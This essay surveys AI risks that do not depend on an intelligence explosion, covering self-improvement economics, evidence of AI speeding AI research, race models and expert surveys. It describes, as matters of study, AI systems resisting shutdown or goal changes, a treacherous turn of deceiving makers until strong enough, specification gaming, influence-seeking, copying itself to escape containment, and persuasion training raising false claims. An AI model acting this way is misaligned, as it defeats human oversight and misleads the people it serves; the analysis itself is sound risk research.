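# Risks from general AI that do not depend on an intelligence explosion

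## General AI, the intelligence explosion, and what it means to set the explosion aside

General AI is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks humans can, such as writing software, planning an experiment or running a business. Since the 1960s, much of the worry about such systems has centred on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems, each gain makes the next come faster, and machines end up far surpassing people. Many of the dangers that researchers describe do not require this feedback loop. Even if AI kept advancing at the industry's ordinary fast pace, companies could race to release systems they poorly understand, firms could replace most human workers, and a small group could use AI to seize power. Nobody knows whether an explosion will happen, so we need to understand how much danger would remain without one.

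Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, distinguished general AI from narrow AI, which performs well at particular tasks such as chess, and listed six dangers that do not depend on an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set a higher standard for generality, requiring performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet only the looser standard for years and still be able to do a great many jobs during that time.

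Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and the wishes of the people it should serve. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system aligned with its owner can still harm everyone else. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could remove. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts days to months.

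### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Burden quotes in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

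Good's claim about design follows from his definition, but he did not justify the word "unquestionably". Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so machines that can design better machines may keep improving at a falling pace. Good gave no reason to think that ability would grow faster than difficulty. He also started from a machine already far beyond any human, which leaves open how fast the world would get to that point and to what extent weaker systems would speed up research on the way.

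For decades the idea stayed speculative. Burden recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge took it up in 1993 and warned of human extinction, and that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". In the 2000s, the default scenario for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, was a single self-modifying system that improves so fast that it gains nearly absolute physical power. Many later critics of AI risk have had this version in mind.

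### The condition for an explosion

Economists have since turned Good's missing step into a condition with numbers in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software: the higher A is, the less computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let L stand for research labour. The model is then

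Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where Ȧ is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ, and λ usually falls short of 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Divide both sides by A and the growth rate comes out as L^λ × A^(−β), so with a fixed workforce each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. This has been the usual state of affairs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

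Now let AI do the research, and hold the stock of chips fixed. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research work. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ−β)

Everything turns on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up as A rises, with no new chips and no new people. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If β is larger, each advance slows the next, even though machines do all the work. The time that a doubling takes changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ) from one doubling to the next, which makes the two cases easy to compare. Let the first doubling take one year:

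| | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.41 times | 0.84 times |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | about 23 years | about 11 weeks |
| First ten doublings together | about 75 years | about 5.2 years |
| All further doublings, without end | never finish | about 6.3 years in total |

In the left-hand column, AI has fully automated AI research and no explosion follows. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3, times as long as the first. The formula therefore gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which some limit has to prevent in practice. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme and call the broader phenomenon "self-sustaining acceleration",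 which is what most people who argue about explosions mean.

### What the equation leaves out

The simple model includes only labour as an input to research, but AI research also requires experiments, which run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. If a thousand extra AI researchers have to queue for the same machines, most of their ideas will go untested. Training data may also run short, and so may human judgement about which questions to pursue, if AI systems prove weak at choosing them.

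The gains from partial automation are also limited. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, the total falls by half, A doubles once, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a while and then fails. They also discuss evidence that past algorithmic gains have helped very large training runs most. In that case, better software would stop producing gains until developers had more chips to run it on.

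Outside the laboratory, the limits are more physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The limits can also be political. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

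Some of the omissions work in the other direction. Revenue from better AI can buy more chips, which can be used to develop still better AI. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the assumption of fixed computing power doesn't match current conditions. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build, but in principle it could provide the extra acceleration that software alone lacks.

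### The evidence in late 2026

Disputes over whether the loop has already started are partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, compared rival uses of the phrase in a July 2026 note. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to later models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and still others for a process that runs without humans.

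The weakest kind of feedback plainly exists. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its shift from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit entire files. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

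Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test of whether the feedback sustains itself. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their estimates, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's staff, surveyed in 2026, put the benefit of using Claude at about fourfold. That is roughly 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. At 15 per cent a point, the benefit over 16 points would have been more than ninefold.

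By this calculation, the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, and the fourfold figure probably overstates its strength. But the calculation averages over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, and the paper acknowledges having almost no direct evidence on the quantity that matters most. It concludes that the loop appears to be strengthening and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

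The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI but calls that share very uncertain.

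This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, a company that keeps adding chips and staff will progress faster as its AI tools improve. That progress would fade if the additions stopped, and METR observed a company that was still adding both. Its benchmark index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 may have made the later pace look more remarkable than it was. However, further automation could increase the pace again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within twelve months, although Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in that finding.

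Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying a full account would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic itself.

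Employees' estimates of their own productivity deserve less weight. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they produced around twelve times as much as they would unaided, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. When reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In the same review, METR faulted Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

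OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a better idea of what AI agents can do unaided. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own products, but both the improvement and the unevenness across tasks are hard to dismiss.

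AI did less well in a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further one per cent had taken them about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a heavily optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 to improve it. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test provides evidence of how AI performs once the easy gains have gone, which is what β measures, but a single contest cannot establish β's value, and later models may do better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys the research literature and finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

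Forecasters have had to revise their estimates upwards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI R&D to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Such an extrapolation is a poor guide because it assumes away the disputed bottlenecks, but AI does now contribute something to its own development. The British government's AI Security Institute was cautious in its *Technical primer* at the end of November, writing that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

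### Three ways for there to be no explosion

Someone who predicts no explosion may mean that the loop never sustains itself, either because β stays above λ in the equation or because a shortage of chips or data holds back research. On this view, AI can still surpass people through larger data centres, more researchers and better tools, but progress slows when investors stop paying for them.

A weaker claim is that progress will be fast but continuous, spread over years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They call this an intelligence explosion, but someone who says "no explosion" and means only "no overnight leap" could agree with almost all of their argument. Continuous progress can also be self-sustaining and accelerating. The right-hand column of the table describes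 a smooth curve, and for the first few years an observer might see only a successful industry.

People who expect gradual acceleration usually argue that systems that help researchers a little will arrive before systems that help them a lot, so research will speed up early and visibly. Those who expect a jump compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which does little below a critical mass. METR's findings fit the gradual view better, since research at Anthropic sped up while humans still directed it, but they don't rule out a threshold at a higher level of capability.

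The most far-reaching way to deny an intelligence explosion is to claim that AI progress will stall near human level, either because training methods stop producing gains or because human ability happens to lie close to some practical limit. Even then, general AI would exist. Developers could run many copies of it at once, around the clock, and the price of running it might keep falling long after its abilities stopped improving. A stall would rule out dangers that require vastly superhuman intelligence, but an employer could still replace an office's staff with AI, and a government could still use it to replace its censors.

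Setting the explosion aside therefore means asking which dangers remain under each of these readings, without predicting whether an explosion will happen. An argument that does not assume an explosion still holds if one occurs. Competition between companies, badly chosen goals and malicious users would all still be present, and people would have less time to respond. An explosion would change how likely some dangers are, however. It would make it easier for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, but a loss of human influence that takes decades might not have time to unfold.

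Most of the risk of catastrophe can lie in futures without an intelligence explosion, even if an explosion would make catastrophe more likely. Suppose someone gives an explosion a one-in-five chance and thinks the risk of catastrophe is p without one and 2p with one. Futures with an explosion then contribute 0.2 × 2p, or 0.4p, to the total risk, and futures without one contribute 0.8p. By this person's estimates, two-thirds of the total risk comes from futures without an explosion.

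## Why the case for danger need not include an explosion

Doubts about an intelligence explosion are grounds for dismissing the danger of AI only if an explosion is the only route to catastrophe. People who doubt that AI is dangerous often argue only against the explosion. As Krakovna summarised their reasoning, an explosion sounds like science fiction and seems very unlikely, so there is not much to worry about. Krakovna thought an explosion relatively likely, but wrote that general AI would worry her as an existential risk even if she knew an explosion could never happen.

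The reasoning Krakovna rejected is still common. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls Good's hypothesis the "foundational premise of the existential-risk thesis" and counts sixty years without an explosion as evidence against it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of claims behind people's opinions on AI risk, records a more careful version, in which AI needs computing infrastructure that takes years to build, so there will be no fast takeoff and society will have time to observe, debate and respond. Unlike the first argument, this one gives a reason why slower progress would be safer. Krakovna's reply was that governments and universities respond slowly to change and might fall behind even if AI took years to overtake people.

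She named six sources of danger:

1. Researchers, companies and governments have professional and economic reasons to build AI that is as powerful as possible, as soon as possible. Krakovna saw no reason why they would stop at human level.
2. An AI system with almost any goal would do better with more computing power, and with nobody able to switch it off or change its goal. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
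3. Optimisation can satisfy a request and defeat its purpose. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal, built a makeshift radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers.
4. Human values are hard to specify. A self-driving car whose only instruction is to reach the airport quickly has no reason to obey speed limits or avoid pedestrians.
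5. A system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. People understand what evolution "wanted" from their appetite for sugar, and this doesn't make them share its aims.
6. Containment is hard. A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers might skip precautions that slow their work down.

Most of the list concerns the AI system's own goals. It mentions misuse only in passing and omits unemployment and the loss of political influence. Parts of the list are also dated. In 2015 it seemed that someone would have to write common sense and ethics into code. Language models have since learned a good deal of both from human text, so the difference between understanding values and adopting them now matters more than the difficulty of writing them down.

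Krakovna's list shows that the sceptical inference has a gap, but we need a fuller argument to show how any of the six dangers would lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

### What a sudden jump contributed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for the danger of AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of it depended on a sudden jump in capability. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of Bostrom's case: misalignment as the source of the danger, a discontinuous jump in what AI can do, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a feedback loop, is the best-known way to get such a jump. But a single discovery could also cause a jump without any feedback loop, and a feedback loop can produce smooth growth instead.

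The jump in capability made it plausible that a single AI system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate the world, a system has to be far ahead of both people and every other AI system. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every week, the leader's system is 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable.

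The assumption of a sudden jump in capability also supported Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If capability grows gradually, less able systems should try the same deception and fail, which would warn people about the problem.

Finally, a sudden jump in capability would rule out trial and error. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the faults, but they couldn't do this with a system that went from harmless to unstoppable in one step. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, if there is a sharp boundary between weak and strong systems, trends and safety techniques from one side usually don't carry over to the other.

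Without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, it becomes much harder to argue that one system will take over without warning, or that people will have no chance to recover from the first serious mistake. But people could still lose control if AI systems were collectively more capable than humans, even if the systems were evenly matched with one another. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misalignment could gradually cause human values to lose their influence over the future, even without a jump. Adamczewski also discussed three dangers that do not depend on misalignment: people could misuse AI, it could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could erode what people value.

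*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that their concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow, although their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds at which capability jumps. A critic quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* objects that the book goes straight from current models to strong superintelligence, skipping the period in which people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of systems. I think this objection is fair to the extent that anyone who says the danger does not depend on a jump should explain what would happen in that period.

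Adamczewski complained that the newer arguments, often made in blog posts, were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the harms they described rarely amounted to an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that Bostrom had already described a slow existential catastrophe in 2002, in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values over a long time. The complaint about detail is somewhat weaker now, because researchers have written longer accounts of gradual decline since 2019. In one, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms accumulate until a shock causes collapse. The other complaint still applies to many of the dangers, because even an enormous disaster is not existential if it isn't permanent.

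### An argument in four premises

The general argument that remains without the jump has four premises:

1. AI systems match or exceed people at most work.
2. People deploy these systems widely and give them authority.
3. What the systems pursue, or what the institutions that use them pursue, departs from what people want.
4. Attempts to correct this fail.

If all four premises hold, people end up in a world run for purposes they don't share, with no way to change it. That is an existential catastrophe if the loss is drastic and permanent. None of them is about speed, and correction can fail for reasons other than a lack of time.

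Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, describe a similar argument, which they call "loss of control via inferiority". In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them, lose control of the future and probably fare badly. Grace and Young compare humanity to a child monarch, who holds official power but is far less competent than the advisers. They also give the good counterargument that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks and have not lost power to it. A driver, for example, can ignore a navigation app. The argument therefore needs the third and fourth premises as well as inferiority.

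The first premise is close to the definition of general AI, although that definition covers only cognitive work, and building sites may need people for longer than offices do. The dangers that researchers usually discuss separately support the other three:

| Kind of risk | Premises | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Competition among developers and states | 2, 4 | Rivals deploy AI early, and anyone who pauses falls behind |
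| Optimising the wrong measure | 3 | The system pursues a proxy instead of the real goal |
| Influence-seeking | 3, 4 | The system gathers power and resists correction |
| Replacement of human labour | 2, 4 | AI takes over the work, and workers lose their bargaining power |
| Automated companies that no one directs | 3 | Competition rewards goals that nobody chose |
| Weakened government and culture | 4 | Voters and institutions lose the ability to change course |
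| Misuse | 3 | The system serves its user at everyone else's expense |

Better alignment would not necessarily make the third premise false, because a perfectly obedient system controlled by a would-be dictator would still satisfy it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which misaligned general AI threatens to disempower humanity, while aligned general AI gives people a dangerous tool. It concludes that the two risks trade off to some extent, because some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

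Some misuse doesn't fit the argument. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen needs neither wide deployment nor a system with authority. The argument for that danger is shorter and requires only a capable tool, someone willing to use it and a failure of defence.

An argument with four premises can look weak because all of them have to be true. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites work from 2016 and 2018 that responds to this concern by separating the many possible paths to catastrophe. A premise that can come true in several ways is more probable than any one of those ways. As an invented example, suppose the first, second and fourth premises have probabilities of 80, 80 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier premises hold. If the third can come true in only one way, with a 20 per cent chance, the probability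 of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. If it can come true in three independent ways, each with a 20 per cent chance, its probability is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and the total rises to about 16 per cent. But real causes are not independent. An intense commercial race would make bad goals, careless users and failed correction more likely together, so simple multiplication can mislead in either direction.

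The fourth premise needs the most evidence because it has to cover everything people might do in response. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline neglect these responses. In his view, the accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but omit feedback that would slow them, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This criticism weakens any claim that decline is the default outcome, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Jedlička himself expects social conflict to make the future less predictable.

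### Other ways to sort the risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional, while an AI race is structural, because competition pushes people into choices that are in no one's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AI systems are a problem internal to the technology. This scheme draws attention to accidents, which the table above leaves out. A well-meaning company with no rivals could still leak a dangerous model or suppress its staff's warnings, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such failures with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Sorting by cause also helps to identify who could act, since the police can arrest a terrorist but can't end a race between governments.

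Grace and Young organize the case for AI danger into ten arguments, giving the premises of each and the main objections, so readers can find the exact claim they dispute. None of the ten has an intelligence explosion as a premise. The one that depends most on pace is that AI could make events move too fast for people to exert meaningful control. Grace and Young warn that the arguments often describe the same scenarios in different terms, so finding five of them persuasive does not mean there are five separate dangers.

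*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether it involves one agent or many. The paper treats sudden and gradual loss of control as different risks, a useful distinction here because only the sudden kind resembles the classic explosion story. Chin remarks that existing categories seem fairly subjective, and the paper's own labels have the same problem. For example, it classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic.

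The most useful scheme for judging whether a harm is existential comes from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who separate how a process starts from how it ends. It may start with misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organisational failure or competitive deployment. It may then pass through a global catastrophe or through a gradual transfer of authority. The possible endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. In simplified notation, their accounting of the probabilities is

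P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. If survivors would almost certainly recover, Q is close to 1 and even a likely catastrophe adds little existential risk. The last term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment, in which no disaster need occur. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities. Their framework does make Adamczewski's complaint about scale more precise, because anyone who calls a harm existential has to explain why recovery would fail, as well as how the harm would begin.

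### Which dangers researchers expect

Early surveys mostly asked experts how likely a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7 per cent, and people in more speculative fields at around 20 per cent. Readers can't tell from such figures what the respondents had in mind. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in a later survey and complains that it raised human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace, who led that survey, replied that it was still important to know whether researchers considered existential risk a concern.

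Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in August 2020 about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and published the results in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and estimated the probability of five scenarios. In one, taken from Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two came from Christiano, one about systems that seek influence and the other about systems that pursue easily measured goals. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

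The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. The typical respondent therefore gave Bostrom's scenario, the closest of the five to an intelligence explosion, about as much weight as war or misuse. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario, though some may have done so because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first.

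These results are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents mostly worked at organisations that already took AI risk seriously, and they answered before chatbots became widely used. The survey also asked them to assume a catastrophe, so it provides no evidence about how likely one is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

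*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent survey that covers a wider range of dangers over a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, answering in three rounds so that they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no additional measures at 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from the centralisation of power and 16.6 per cent from competitive dynamics. They agreed little on which three risks concerned them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists.

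The percentages are high partly because the survey defines catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The survey therefore provides little evidence about existential risk, but it shows that experts see several serious dangers within five years, including some that come from how people use and compete over AI. The experts expected pragmatic, cost-effective measures to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics to 7 per cent, one of the largest falls in the survey, but they also named race pressures and the advantage of moving first as factors that enable the most severe risks.

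## Competition among developers and states

Developers who all want to avoid a disaster can still take more risk than any of them would like. Testing a new AI model and fixing the faults found takes time. A developer that skips some of this work can release its product earlier and win customers, investors and researchers from more careful rivals. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut back on precautions, and when one does, its rivals have more reason to do the same.

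A race among AI developers requires only a reward for being ahead, such as the ordinary profits available in most industries. An intelligence explosion would make the reward larger, because a small lead could become a decisive one, but a race can start without it. Competition can also push the companies that buy AI to adopt it before they understand it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

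c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for every team.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

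Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can do one of two things:

- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected value is s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected value.

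The leader keeps its place as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Since the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Both teams would prefer the leader to win with full precautions, which would raise the leader's expected value from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8 and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the runner-up gets nothing unless it wins, so it has no reason to let the leader win safely. The leader's safety level then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

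Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
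| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change the outcome. If it reduces its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of overtaking the others rises by only ε/μ. With n teams, it also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case the reduction only makes its AI less safe. A team that knows it is slightly behind can calculate exactly how much safety it has to give up to overtake the leader.

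There are exceptions. When both μ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. When μ is high and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### How far to trust the model

Several assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It has a single finishing line and gives nothing extra for second place, whereas real companies release one product after another and can earn a great deal in second place. The model also has no government, and it treats every precaution as a disadvantage. Participants in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised both points and argued that developers need some kinds of safety to make AI work at all. An AI agent that deletes its customers' files is a bad product, for example,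 but this gives companies a reason to fix only the faults that customers notice.

Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a company in fifth place could release something dangerous. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. If they had to guess, the team that most underestimated the danger would cut the most precautions and be more likely to win. Small risks also add up over repeated races. If each release carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 releases would be about 40 per cent.

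The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts. The model does show that a race can be dangerous even if every team understands the risk and would suffer from a disaster. It also predicts that a leader can be more cautious when its lead is large and its rivals are not very hostile, a prediction we can compare with what companies do.

### Training AI to win customers, votes and attention

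Competition can also make AI less honest without anyone deciding to drop a precaution. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

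El and Zou had a model write two messages about the same item during training. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. In one training method, El and Zou trained the first model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had a larger model, GPT-4o, check its messages for false claims and other harmful content.

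These are the results for the method that used the comments:

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
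| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

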